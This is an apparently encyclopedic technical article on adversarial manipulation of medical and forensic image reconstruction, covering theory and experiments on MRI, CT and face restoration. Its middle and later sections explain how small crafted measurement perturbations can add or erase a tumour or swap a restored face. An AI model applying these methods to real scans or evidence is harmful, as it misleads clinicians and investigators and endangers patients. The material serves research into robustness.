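# Adversarial manipulation of image restoration and reconstruction in medical and forensic imaging

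## How incomplete or degraded measurements become images

Image reconstruction computes a picture from indirect measurements, such as the radio signals from a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner or the X-ray projections from a computed tomography (CT) scanner. Image restoration estimates a clean picture from a degraded one, for example by denoising, deblurring or super-resolution, which enlarges a small photograph and adds detail. Every MRI and CT scan depends on reconstruction, and an investigator may use restoration when a surveillance camera has recorded a face in only a few dozen pixels. In both settings, the measurements do not fully determine the picture, and software fills in the rest. In adversarial manipulation, someone exploits this by altering the measurements, often too slightly for anyone to notice, or by tampering with the software or its training data, so that the computed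 picture is wrong in a way that suits them.

### The forward model

One equation covers most of these tasks:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image, written as a long list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. The matrix A describes what the scanner or camera does to the image, and e is noise. Engineers call this the forward model because it runs from image to measurements, while reconstruction and restoration have to run it backwards. Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, fit denoising, MRI, CT and super-resolution into this one form. The difficulty begins when y holds fewer numbers than x, or when noise swamps some of them, because many different images then fit the same data. (The changes to x that leave noiseless measurements exactly as they were form the null space of A.)

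An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies, and this raw data is called k-space. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and brightness, and high frequencies carry edges and texture. An inverse Fourier transform converts complete k-space data into an image. Collecting all of it can easily take more than 30 minutes, during which patients become uncomfortable and move, according to *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a large public collection of raw scans. Scanners therefore skip part of k-space. To imitate this, the fastMRI team deleted lines from complete scans until a quarter or an eighth remained, always keeping a central band of low frequencies. In this case A is a Fourier transform followed by a mask that removes the skipped lines. Applying the inverse transform directly to the remaining data gives an image with aliasing, in which parts of the anatomy fold over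 one another. With a single receiver coil, infinitely many images match the remaining data. Most scanners have several coils, whose differing views supply some of the missing information, but Zbontar and colleagues put the resulting speed-up in clinics at two- to threefold.

In CT, a detector measures the intensity of an X-ray beam after it crosses the body. The negative logarithm of the ratio of this intensity to the beam's initial intensity equals the total attenuation along its path. These totals, measured at many beam positions and angles, make up the sinogram. Here A is the Radon transform, which computes the totals from an image. X-rays can harm patients, so clinics try to keep the dose low. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to lower it. The scanner can emit fewer photons, which makes the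 readings noisier, or measure from fewer angles, which can cause severe artefacts.

Two simulated datasets show the difference between degraded and incomplete measurements. *The LoDoPaB-CT Dataset* (Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) uses 1,000 angles with 513 beams each for images of 362 × 362 pixels. That gives 513,000 readings for 131,044 unknowns, which is ample, but at an average of 4,096 photons per detector pixel before any absorption, the readings are noisy, and inverting the Radon transform amplifies the noise. *Computed Tomography Reconstruction Using Deep Image Prior and Learned Reconstruction Methods* (2020) includes a sparse-view test with 30 angles and 183 beams each, so 5,490 readings have to determine 16,384 pixels.

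A camera captures less detail in a distant face because the face covers few pixels, and each pixel averages over a patch of skin, eye or hair. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023) shrank faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise, and restored them to 512 × 512 pixels, or 256 output pixels for every input pixel. With real photographs, A is also unknown. *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) handles this by assuming a chain of blur, shrinking, noise and JPEG compression, and randomly varying the strength of each when making training images. JPEG compression is not linear, so y = Ax + e is only an approximation here. *Bridging Information Asymmetry* (2026) adds that the person's identity is usually unknown too, which is why face restoration needs strong assumptions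 about what faces look like.

In all three cases, later processing cannot recover diagnostic details that the device did not measure, a limit that Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration point out in *Hallucinations in medical devices*. A method may compensate with knowledge drawn from other people's images, but that knowledge is not specific to the patient being imaged.

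### Families of methods

Filtered back projection is the standard classical method for CT. It sharpens each projection with a filter, spreads the result back across the image along the direction of the beams, and sums the results from all angles. It uses almost no assumptions about anatomy, and noisy data leave streaks in the image. The simplest MRI counterpart fills the unmeasured parts of k-space with zeros and applies the inverse Fourier transform.

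Total variation methods search for the image that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch with the data. The second, weighted by λ, penalises implausible images. For total variation, R(x) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the method favours smooth areas with sharp edges between them. Zbontar and colleagues found this method effective for some kinds of scan but prone to removing detail.

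Neural networks replace the hand-written penalty with patterns learned from examples, usually pairs of poor measurements and good images. A direct network maps raw data to an image in one step. AUTOMAP, an early example that Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) describe in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, does not have A built in and learns the whole conversion from k-space to image. A post-processing network cleans up a rough classical reconstruction. It is usually a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages to capture wide context and then enlarges it.

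Unrolled networks bring A back in. Their designers take an iterative algorithm for the minimisation above, fix the number of rounds, and let a small network do the work of the penalty in each round. In the End-to-End VarNet of Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020), from *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, one round updates the current estimate of k-space, kₜ, as follows:

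kₜ₊₁ = kₜ − ηₜM(kₜ − y) + G(kₜ)

M selects the lines that the scanner measured, so the middle term pulls the estimate towards the recorded values on those lines and leaves the skipped lines unchanged. The step size ηₜ is learned in training. G turns the estimate into an image, runs a U-Net on it and converts the result back to k-space. VarNet repeats this update 12 times and has about 30 million parameters. Heckel and colleagues count unrolled networks among the best performers for MRI. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstructions of a brain scan. The unrolled network trained on complete scans suppressed artefacts best but also produced a few subtle synthetic features.

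The last two families aim at realism. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. GFPGAN, a face restoration program from Wang and colleagues at Tencent, first uses a U-Net to remove blur and noise. The U-Net's output then guides StyleGAN2, a generator already trained to produce convincing faces. GFPGAN restores the face in a single pass, and much of the fine texture comes from StyleGAN2. *Boosting Cross-Quality Face Verification using Blind Face Restoration* (2023), which covers checking whether two photographs of unequal quality show the same person, describes such programs as filling in missing or altered facial information.

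A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise from images step by step. Çukur and colleagues explain that reconstruction starts from pure random noise. After each denoising step, a correction makes the image consistent with the measurements again. Reconstruction is slow, but the same trained model can work with different sampling patterns.

Daras and colleagues explain why realistic images call for methods of this kind. A network trained to minimise squared pixel error will at best return the average of all plausible images, which may look blurred. Sampling one plausible image instead gives a sharp picture, but it is only one of many consistent with the data.

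Filtered back projection, total variation with fixed settings, GFPGAN, and the direct, post-processing and unrolled networks above are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A GAN could in principle take a random input and give varied results, but Ohayon and colleagues note that this input tends to have little effect on a trained generator's output, which is why many developers leave it out. Diffusion models are normally stochastic, but some versions, which Daras and colleagues also cover, use randomness only for the starting noise and become deterministic once that noise is fixed.

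### Measuring quality and stability

Two scores dominate the literature. The peak signal-to-noise ratio is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max² / MSE)

where max is the peak brightness (Leuschner and colleagues use the brightness range) and MSE is the average squared pixel error. Ten more decibels mean a tenfold smaller MSE. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares average brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows that slide across the two images, and reaches 1 for a perfect match. On the LoDoPaB test images, Leuschner and colleagues measured 24.43 dB and 0.426 for filtered back projection; a U-Net that cleaned up its output reached 34.24 dB and 0.820. VarNet scored 40 dB and 0.930 on knee scans at fourfold acceleration, and 37 dB and 0.890 at eightfold.

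An image can score well despite a serious local error. If a 320 × 320 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1 is perfect except for a 10 × 10 pixel patch that is wrong by 0.5, its MSE is about 0.00024 and its PSNR is about 36 dB, close to VarNet's result at eightfold acceleration. At the resolution of the fastMRI knee scans, that patch is five millimetres across. Sriram and colleagues warn of the same weakness, noting that clinically important details tend to be subtle and to occupy small regions.

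PSNR and SSIM also require the true image, which nobody has for a real patient or suspect. One can check data consistency without it by passing the output x̂ back through the forward model A and measuring how far Ax̂ is from the measurements y. A large gap reveals an error, but a small one is weaker evidence that the image is correct, because a wrong image can also fit incomplete data.

Stability is a separate property. The Lipschitz constant of a method f is the smallest number K for which

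‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ ≤ K‖y₁ − y₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs, where ‖·‖ is ordinary distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). Suppose a program enlarges a two-pixel picture to four pixels, and the input changes from (100, 120) to (101, 120), a distance of 1. If the program simply copies each pixel twice, two output pixels change by 1 and the output moves by √2, or about 1.4. If another program responds by changing all four pixels by 20, its output moves by √(4 × 20²) = 40, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 40. It may be higher, since some other pair of inputs could do worse. Gandikota and colleagues note that computing the exact constant is extremely expensive even for networks of moderate size. Researchers therefore often search for bad pairs and report the largest or average ratio they find, which gives a lower bound.

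### The general form of an attack

An adversarial perturbation is such a bad pair made on purpose. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, define these perturbations as worst-case alterations of an input that should look harmless to a person and yet cause a model to make mistakes. For a method f and measurements y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

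maximise L(f(y + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps the change small. In many studies, no single measurement may change by more than ε. Gandikota and colleagues, for example, allowed changes of up to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the sinogram's intensity range.

The loss L defines the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, it is the distance between the attacked output and the normal one. In a targeted attack, it measures how close the output is to a chosen picture. Buğday and colleagues compare the output with that picture inside a small region and with the normal output everywhere else, so that only the region changes. In a universal attack, the attacker sums the loss over many scans to find one δ that disturbs them all.

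The attacker solves this problem approximately, using gradient steps. They start with a δ of zero or a little random noise, run the method on y + δ and compute L. They then use backpropagation, the calculation that also trains neural networks, to find whether raising or lowering each measurement would increase L, and how steeply. They move each value slightly in the direction that increases L, trim any change that exceeds ε, and repeat. Gandikota and colleagues used 20 repetitions to compare CT methods, and Buğday and colleagues used 150 for MRI. Backpropagation requires the method's parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

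Random noise of the same size changes L far less because its effects mostly cancel. If all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 face influence L equally and each changes by ε, the total effect is 1,024 times that of one pixel when every change pushes L in the same direction. When the directions are random, the total is typically only √1,024, or 32, times that of one pixel. The Lipschitz constant K limits the damage in both cases, since the output cannot move further than K times the size of δ.

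Someone can interfere with a computed image at four points, one of which is the measurements. The other three require different access, and some require no calculation of this kind.

| Point of interference | Access needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Ability to change raw scanner data or the low-quality photograph before processing; for a white-box attack, also the method's parameters | A realistic but wrong image from an input that looks normal |
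| Training data | Ability to add or alter examples before training | A model that regularly adds or removes certain features, or one with a backdoor |
| Model | Ability to alter or replace the software or its parameters | Normal output until a particular input pattern sets off hidden behaviour |
| Finished image | Ability to change the stored scan or enhanced photograph | A feature added or erased directly, whatever method produced the image |

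## Why realistic output makes deterministic restoration unstable

*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff* (Ohayon et al., ICML 2024) proves that a deterministic restoration method must be unstable if its images are both realistic and consistent with the measurements. As the method approaches perfection on both criteria, its Lipschitz constant must grow without bound. For an attacker, this means that there are two ordinary measurements that look almost identical but produce very different images.

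The instability comes from ambiguous inputs. A face that is 32 pixels wide could belong to many people, but a deterministic method returns only one face for each photograph. For its outputs over many photographs to show the full variety of real faces, it has to return very different faces for nearly identical photographs.

### Realism and consistency in one number

Realism and consistency are each easy to achieve alone. A program that ignored its input and returned random photographs of real people would produce perfectly realistic output, and a blurred enlargement can be perfectly consistent with the small photograph it came from. Ohayon and colleagues therefore judge each image together with its measurements. Many true images x, paired with their measurements y, form a cloud of points (x, y). Running the method f on the same measurements gives a second cloud, (f(y), y). If the two clouds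 were indistinguishable, the method would be as realistic and as consistent as possible.

The joint perceptual index, W, is the Wasserstein distance between the clouds, which is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by pairing every point in one cloud with a point in the other. The theorem also covers versions that average a power of the distance. A lower W is better. Both kinds of failure raise it, because the strangers' faces come with the wrong measurements and the blurred enlargements lie far from any real face.

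W reaches zero only if the outputs for each measurement vary exactly as the true images behind it do. This requires posterior sampling, which means drawing at random from the images that could have produced the measurement, each in proportion to its probability. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that, for noiseless measurements, only posterior sampling is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. A deterministic method gives one output per measurement, so its W stays above zero whenever several images are possible. The later theorem describes what happens as W gets small.

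### The bound and its proof

For a deterministic method f, the theorem states that

Lip(f) ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant and m₁ and m₂ are positive constants. Its main condition is that the measurements do not determine the image: for a nonzero share of measurements, more than one true image must be possible. Noise, blur, shrinking and missing data can all create this situation. The design and training of the network play no part. For any limit γ that one cares to set, a single pair of constants serves every deterministic method with W no larger than γ. The constants depend on the images, the degradation and γ.

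The proof shows that ambiguity can force a method's output to change sharply between nearby measurements. If the measurements leave the image open, then for some share of them there are two groups of plausible images, each with a probability of at least k, and every image in one group is at least a distance β from every image in the other. Suppose W is small. Each true pair (x, y) is matched with one of the method's pairs, and matched pairs are W apart on average. Only a few can be much further apart than average, so most are within t√W of each other, for some fixed number t. If t is large enough, there is a measurement y for which each group contains an image x whose pair (x, y) has a match this close.

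Those two partners are outputs for measurements y₁ and y₂. Both measurements lie within t√W of y, so they are at most 2t√W apart. The outputs f(y₁) and f(y₂) lie within t√W of two images that are at least β apart, which leaves at least β − 2t√W between them. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore at least

(β − 2t√W) / (2t√W) = (β/2t)/√W − 1

This is the theorem, with m₁ = β/2t and m₂ = 1 for ordinary distance. As W shrinks, the two measurements get closer together while the two outputs stay apart.

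### A two-valued example

Suppose the measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true value is +1 or −1 with equal chance, whatever the measurement. Plotted on a graph, the pairs of measurement and true value fill two horizontal lines, one at +1 and one at −1. A method that always returns 0 is perfectly stable, but each of its points is a distance of 1 from the nearest line, so W = 1. If the method always returns +1 instead, half the points have to travel a distance of 2 to reach the line at −1, so W is again 1.

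A deterministic method can do better only by switching between +1 and −1. Suppose it returns +1 on the first tenth of the range, −1 on the next, and so on, with a straight ramp of width 0.01 at each switch. The output changes by 2 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of 200. W is still above zero, partly because each flat stretch contains only one of the two values. Sliding half the points in every interval sideways by 0.1 evens them out, which adds an average of 0.05 to W. The nine ramps cover 9% of the measurements, and outputs there are on average 0.5 from the nearer line, which adds another 0.045. W is therefore about 0.095.

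Shrinking the intervals to 0.01 and the ramps to 0.0001 raises the slope to 20,000. Sliding contributes 0.005 to W and the ramps add just under 0.005, so W is about 0.01. Reducing W tenfold here multiplies the slope by a hundred. Shortening only the intervals would not have reduced W. With intervals of 0.02 and ramps still at 0.01, nearly half of all outputs would be on a ramp, and W would rise to about 0.25.

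In effect, the method uses the last digits of the measurement as its random numbers. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, proved a parallel result for generators that turn random noise into data with a deterministic network. The network needs a large Lipschitz constant to imitate data that fall into well-separated groups.

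Common tests of realism can reward this behaviour. In the 2022 paper, Ohayon and colleagues drew points evenly from a disc and used a method to predict each point's vertical coordinate from its horizontal one. A gentle curve of predictions covered little of the disc, but a rapidly oscillating curve, still with only one output per input, scored almost perfectly on precision (whether outputs look like real data) and recall (whether they cover all of it) in a test with 1,000 samples.

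### Accuracy and realism have different costs

A restoration method's "performance" can mean its distortion or its perceptual quality, and only perceptual quality matters for the theorem. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between an output and the true image, which PSNR and SSIM are meant to measure. Perceptual quality is how closely the statistics of the outputs, taken as a population, match those of real images. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) separated the two and showed that, beyond a certain boundary, a method cannot improve one without giving up some of the other, whichever measure of distortion is used.

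For squared error, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact boundary. In the notation of *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026), the smallest possible error at a perceptual distance P from real images is

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

for P up to P*. Here D* is the lowest error that any method can reach, which it does by returning the average of all plausible images, and P* is the distance between those averages and real images.

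In the two-valued example, the average is 0, which has a mean squared error of 1, the lowest possible, and a slope of zero. A method that returns +1 or −1 is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is 2. (Posterior sampling always has exactly twice the minimum error, as Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) note in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*.) The most accurate answer is therefore also the most stable, while the realistic method has a larger error as well as a slope of 20,000.

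Ohayon and colleagues tested the theorem on a slightly richer toy problem. The true value x follows a standard normal distribution, and the measurement is y = x + e, where e is noise of the same size. They trained a small network with a GAN loss whose discriminator receives pairs of value and measurement, so training lowers W. They also added a penalty, with an adjustable weight, on output changes caused by small random shifts in the input. With a strong penalty, the network learned a smooth curve. As they weakened the penalty, W fell, the average ratio of output change to input change rose, and the curve became a zigzag across the range of plausible values.

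This toy is simple enough to compare the zigzag with exact formulas:

| Rule | Output | Slope | Mean squared error | Realistic as a population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, the values are too bunched |
| Lowest error among perfectly realistic rules | y/√2 | 0.71 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Posterior sampling | y/2 plus fresh random noise | 0.5 with the noise held fixed | 1 | Yes, and W = 0 |

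The rule in the middle row, y/√2, is deterministic, stable and perfectly realistic, so realism alone does not force instability. The theorem permits this rule because the rule is not fully consistent, which is a stricter requirement than the data consistency check described earlier. When measurements are noisy, a fully consistent method must leave a remainder, y − f(y), that behaves like the real noise. In this toy example, the real noise has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of x. The remainder of the rule y/√2 has a standard deviation of about 0.41, and the output determines it completely.

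Ohayon and colleagues also point out that the rule does badly on unusual inputs. Its expected error at a given measurement is about 0.5 + 0.043y², which exceeds that of posterior sampling when |y| > 3.4, or for about 1.6% of measurements. Someone who wants a natural-looking and fairly accurate picture might well accept both flaws. If so, the theorem still allows a stable deterministic restorer, at least when the noise is substantial.

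High accuracy can also cause instability, for a different reason. Gottschling and colleagues proved that a method must have a high Lipschitz constant if it accurately recovers two distinct images whose measurements are nearly the same. This instability comes from recovering more than the measurements support, so the proof does not imply that methods returning averages of plausible images are unstable.

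### Tests on trained networks

To see whether real software follows the pattern, Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 published super-resolution models that enlarge images fourfold. Two were versions of SwinIR, one trained with a GAN loss for realism and the other for high PSNR. The models were run on the 100 test images from DIV2K, a standard photograph collection. The images were degraded in three ways, two taken from public competitions and the third ordinary smooth shrinking.

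For each image and model, they computed an adversarial perturbation that changed no pixel by more than one grey level out of 255. The PSNR between the original and perturbed inputs was at least 48.13 dB, so people cannot see the difference. They divided the change in the output by the change in the input and averaged this ratio over all images to get a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

Nobody can compute W exactly for photographs, so Ohayon and colleagues instead adapted the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common score for realism, to pairs of images. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of features, and FID measures how far the features of one set of pictures are from those of another. They cut 46,500 patches of 32 × 32 pixels from the inputs, took the matching 128 × 128 patches from the true images and from the outputs, and joined the features of each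 input patch to those of its matching patch. This joint FID is low only if the outputs both look real and match their inputs.

Under all three degradations, models with a lower joint FID had a higher average ratio. In a side-by-side comparison, the GAN version of SwinIR had the best joint score and the largest change in output. The relation also appeared with joint versions of precision and recall. Another substitute, based on a different realism score, adds little evidence because it responded only to realism and not to the match with the input.

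This is good evidence that the effect occurs in ordinary software with invisible perturbations. But it is a correlation across models that also differ in design and training data, and the main plots leave out models far from the trade-off curve (an appendix shows them all). Every deterministic model with a good joint score was a GAN, so this test cannot separate the effect of realism from an effect specific to GAN training.

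Ohayon and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in 2022. They hid the top three quarters of face photographs and trained networks of one design to fill in the missing part. The networks copied the visible quarter unchanged, so the result was always consistent with the visible part. Some networks received random numbers as an extra input and others did not. For each kind, the researchers trained one version for realism alone and another with an added penalty for sensitivity to adversarial perturbations.

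| Network | FID without penalty | FID with penalty | Recall without penalty | Recall with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 14.37 | 39.09 | 0.382 | 0.022 |
| Stochastic | 14.10 | 19.27 | 0.388 | 0.268 |

The penalty made both kinds of network far more stable, and to a similar degree, but the deterministic network lost almost all of its variety, with a recall of 0.022. In a companion test on super-resolution at factors of 4, 8 and 16, the stabilised deterministic network always had the worst FID, and its gap to the others widened as the factor grew. That fits the theorem, since the more an image is shrunk, the more faces could have produced the same input.

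### How far the theorem reaches

For photographs or scans, nobody knows m₁ and m₂, so the theorem cannot give a minimum Lipschitz constant for a measured W. The bound may also be very loose. In the two-valued example with γ = 0.1, working through the proof gives m₁ of about 0.79 and m₂ of 1. These values guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.6 for the slower pattern and 6.9 for the faster one, while the actual slopes were 200 and 20,000. The theorem shows that the constant must grow without limit as W approaches zero, but it gives very little information about the constant's size at any particular W.

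A Lipschitz constant also depends only on the worst pair of inputs, so a program could have an enormous constant because of one unusual pair and still behave well on every photograph it is given. However, the proof's inequalities imply that as W goes to zero, so does the share of ambiguous measurements with no steep pair nearby. In the two-valued example, only 1% of measurements lie on a ramp in the faster pattern, yet a shift of about 0.01 is enough to flip the output from any starting point. The limit guarantees nothing at the W of real programs. The measured averages are better evidence there, and they show sensitivity around typical photographs.

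Even then, if several faces fit the measurements, a tiny perturbation may only swap one plausible face for another, so a changed output is not necessarily false. Ohayon and colleagues used this to explore the range of plausible faces with GFPGAN. They searched around one low-resolution photograph for inputs whose outputs differed as much as possible, and obtained faces with different hair and apparent gender. The same instability is harmful when an attacker chooses which plausible face appears, and their paper includes such an attack.

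The theorem does not cover stochastic methods, because they can use fresh random numbers to produce the variety that a deterministic method has to get from its input. But a random input does not protect a network whose output barely depends on it. In the face-filling experiment, the stochastic network without the penalty gave nearly the same output every time, with pixels varying by 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.105 for the stabilised version. It was almost as sensitive as its deterministic counterpart.

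Users often still have reasons to prefer a deterministic method. A radiologist who processes a scan twice would not want two different images, and choosing among many samples takes time.

### One-step diffusion and flow-based restorers

When Ohayon and colleagues ran their tests, the leading deterministic methods were GANs. The theorem has since become relevant to diffusion models too, because developers compress their many steps into one to save time. According to Weng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Restoration and Generation in One-step Diffusion for Real-World Image Super-Resolution*, this usually replaces the original random process with a deterministic mapping. Some developers remove the randomness on purpose. The deterministic restorer in *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026), which prepares images for recognition software,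 beat the pooled predictions from four runs of an earlier stochastic restorer.

Flow-based restorers gradually move an image from a starting point, such as the degraded photograph with a little noise added, to a finished picture. A network supplies the velocity at every moment. Once the starting noise is fixed, the path is deterministic. Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* how errors can grow along it. If the velocity has a Lipschitz constant of ρ, a change in the starting photograph can grow by a factor of up to e^ρ, which is 2.7 for ρ = 1 and 148 for ρ = 5.

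Ordinary training does not keep ρ small. *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026) warns that low training error does not guarantee that a deterministic sampler is stable. *Instability in Diffusion ODEs* (2025) attributes inaccurate reconstructions to this kind of amplification.

Hotegni and colleagues also measured how much existing face restorers amplify small changes. They used 3,000 degraded faces of 512 × 512 pixels and perturbations with a typical size of up to 1% of the brightness range. They kept any random numbers the same in the normal and perturbed runs. The gain is the same output-to-input ratio as before.

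| Restorer | How it works | Mean gain | FID (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIR | Flow in a compressed version of the image, five steps | 12.82 | 39.9 |
| OSDFace | Diffusion in one step | 4.99 | 43.6 |
| GFPGAN | GAN in one pass | 3.01 | 46.2 |
| DiffBIR | Diffusion from pure noise, guided by the photograph | 0.90 | 57.7 |
| FlowIE | Flow from pure noise, guided by the photograph | 0.64 | 50.9 |
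| PMRF | Flow from an average estimate, 100 steps | 0.47 | 35.8 |

OSDFace is more sensitive than GFPGAN and slightly more realistic, so the problem is not limited to GANs. The two methods that start from pure noise do not amplify on average, as expected if randomness supplies the variety. Surprisingly, PMRF has both the best realism score in the table and the lowest gain.

The aim of PMRF, the method from *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, explains much of this. PMRF first estimates the average of all plausible faces, then moves that average to a realistic face by the shortest route it can learn. It is designed to approximate the most accurate of the perfectly realistic rules, the equivalent of y/√2 in the toy example, and not to imitate posterior sampling. Ohayon and colleagues had to add a little noise to the estimated average, because a deterministic map from the narrow set of averages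 to the much richer set of real faces has singularities, where it would have to stretch its input without limit.

PMRF's result does not contradict the theorem. FID measures how closely the outputs as a group resemble real faces, not whether each face matches its photograph, and Hotegni and colleagues did not measure the joint index. The reported gains are probably underestimates for every method in the table. The search for each perturbation used only 40 queries to find a direction among 786,432 pixel values, and had no access to the restorer's parameters. A white-box attack would probably find directions with higher gains.

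## How missing measurements allow false details

The perception-robustness theorem applies to methods whose images are both realistic and consistent with the measurements. A second weakness does not depend on realism. If the measurements contain no information about part of an image, a method has to fill in that part by other means, and even a perfectly stable method can fill it in incorrectly.

### A two-pixel example

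If an image has two pixels and the device records only their sum, the images (5, 5) and (9, 1) both give 10. Their difference, (4, −4), sums to zero, so it lies in the null space. A deterministic method receives the same number in both cases and returns the same picture, so it cannot recover both images. The two images are √(4² + 4²), or about 5.66, apart, so the returned picture must differ from at least one of them by at least half that distance, about 2.83.

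If the second image is instead (9, 1.01), its sum is 10.01, so the two images give slightly different measurements and a method can in principle recover both. A method that does so must change its output by 5.65 when its input changes by 0.01, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 565. If the true image is (5, 5), an attacker who raises the measurement by 0.1% makes this method output (9, 1.01), which has a bright left pixel that is not in the true image. Noise of the same size can have the same effect.

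| Method | Output for (5, 5) | Output for (9, 1.01) | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the sum equally | (5, 5) | (5.005, 5.005) | 0.71 |
| Give 90% to the left pixel | (9, 1) | (9.009, 1.001) | 0.91 |
| Give 70% to the left pixel | (7, 3) | (7.007, 3.003) | 0.76 |
| Recover both exactly | (5, 5) | (9, 1.01) | at least 565 |

The equal split misses a real bright pixel, and the 90% rule adds a false one. Both rules are very stable. The 70% rule falls between these two and is moderately wrong about both images.

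Outside knowledge can settle the matter. If every true image had two equal pixels, the equal split would always be right.

Null spaces in real imaging problems are very large. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; revised version in *SIAM Review*, 2025) gives the example of a 256 × 256 pixel MRI image with a quarter of k-space measured. That leaves 16,384 measurements for 65,536 unknowns, so the null space has 49,152 dimensions. ("Kernel" is another word for null space.) Deblurring may have no null space, but some changes to the image barely affect the measurements, like the difference between (5, 5) and (9, 1.01). *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question* (Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues) analyses the resulting trade-off between accuracy and stability in problems that have enough measurements but amplify noise.

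### Too much accuracy causes instability

Theorem 4.5 of Gottschling and colleagues generalises the last row of the table. Take two images x and x′ whose measurements differ by at most η, and a continuous method f that recovers both with an error below η. Then, for changes of size η around the measurements of x, the Lipschitz constant of f is at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

Each output lies within η of its true image, so the outputs are at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, while the inputs are at most η apart. For (5, 5) and (9, 1.01), with η = 0.01, the formula gives 563, just under the 565 found directly. The bound grows without limit as the errors and the gap between the measurements shrink.

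The same theorem identifies a perturbation that produces a false detail: A(x′ − x), the difference between the measurements of the two images. Adding it to the measurements of x gives exactly the measurements of x′, so the method returns a close copy of x′. If x′ is the same scan with a tumour added, the patient appears to have a tumour. Subtracting the perturbation from the measurements of a patient who does have the tumour erases it from the image. For a method that recovers such tumours accurately, the attack therefore needs the smallest perturbation when the tumour affects the measurements least.

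Inconsistent performance also makes a method's output change sharply between similar measurements. This happens when the method recovers x well but returns something very different for a nearby x′.

Ordinary training can create these conditions because it pushes the network toward low error on every training image, even when two images have nearly identical measurements. Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and stability with three versions of a network called ItNet, trained on the same images with about 17% of the frequencies measured. Training without noise produced the most accurate but least stable version, while training with heavy noise produced the opposite.

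### Random noise

Because f is continuous, every perturbation in a small ball around the bad perturbation A(x′ − x) has nearly the same effect. Gottschling and colleagues conclude that failures "are not rare events", but their theorem is weaker than this phrase suggests. If the noise can take any value, the probability of a failure is above zero but could still be tiny. The theorem also shows that for some Gaussian noise with a small mean, this probability is arbitrarily close to 1. Such noise can be constructed by centring it on the bad perturbation and making its spread very small, but there is no reason to expect a scanner to produce it.

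A further result, which holds under narrower conditions, allows the spread of the noise to shrink as the number of measurements grows. The probability still approaches 1 only if the mean of the noise is close to the difference between the two sets of measurements.

Ordinary noise is also far less harmful than an attacker's perturbation of the same size, because its effects mostly cancel.

The accompanying experiments are mixed in the same way. Ordinary Gaussian noise with a mean of zero caused DeepMRI-net, which reconstructs images from a third of k-space, to remove a feature from an image, and the result looked realistic. For AUTOMAP, the direct network described earlier, Gottschling and colleagues centred the noise on worst-case perturbations they had computed for a different image. The output broke down badly, but a practitioner could easily recognise the artefacts as faults. The AUTOMAP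 test is better evidence about attacks that carry over between images than about failures that occur by chance.

### Stable methods can transfer details

A stable method can also produce false details, as the 90% rule does. Theorem 4.1 covers this case. Suppose the measurements of a detail d are no larger than δ, and a method with Lipschitz constant L recovers the image x + d to within δ. If the true image is x and the noise is no larger than δ, the method still returns an image within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d. The noisy measurements of x differ from those of x + d by at most 2δ, so the outputs differ by at most 2Lδ, and the error in recovering x + d adds at most δ. A smaller L tightens this bound, so the output is guaranteed to reproduce the false detail more closely.

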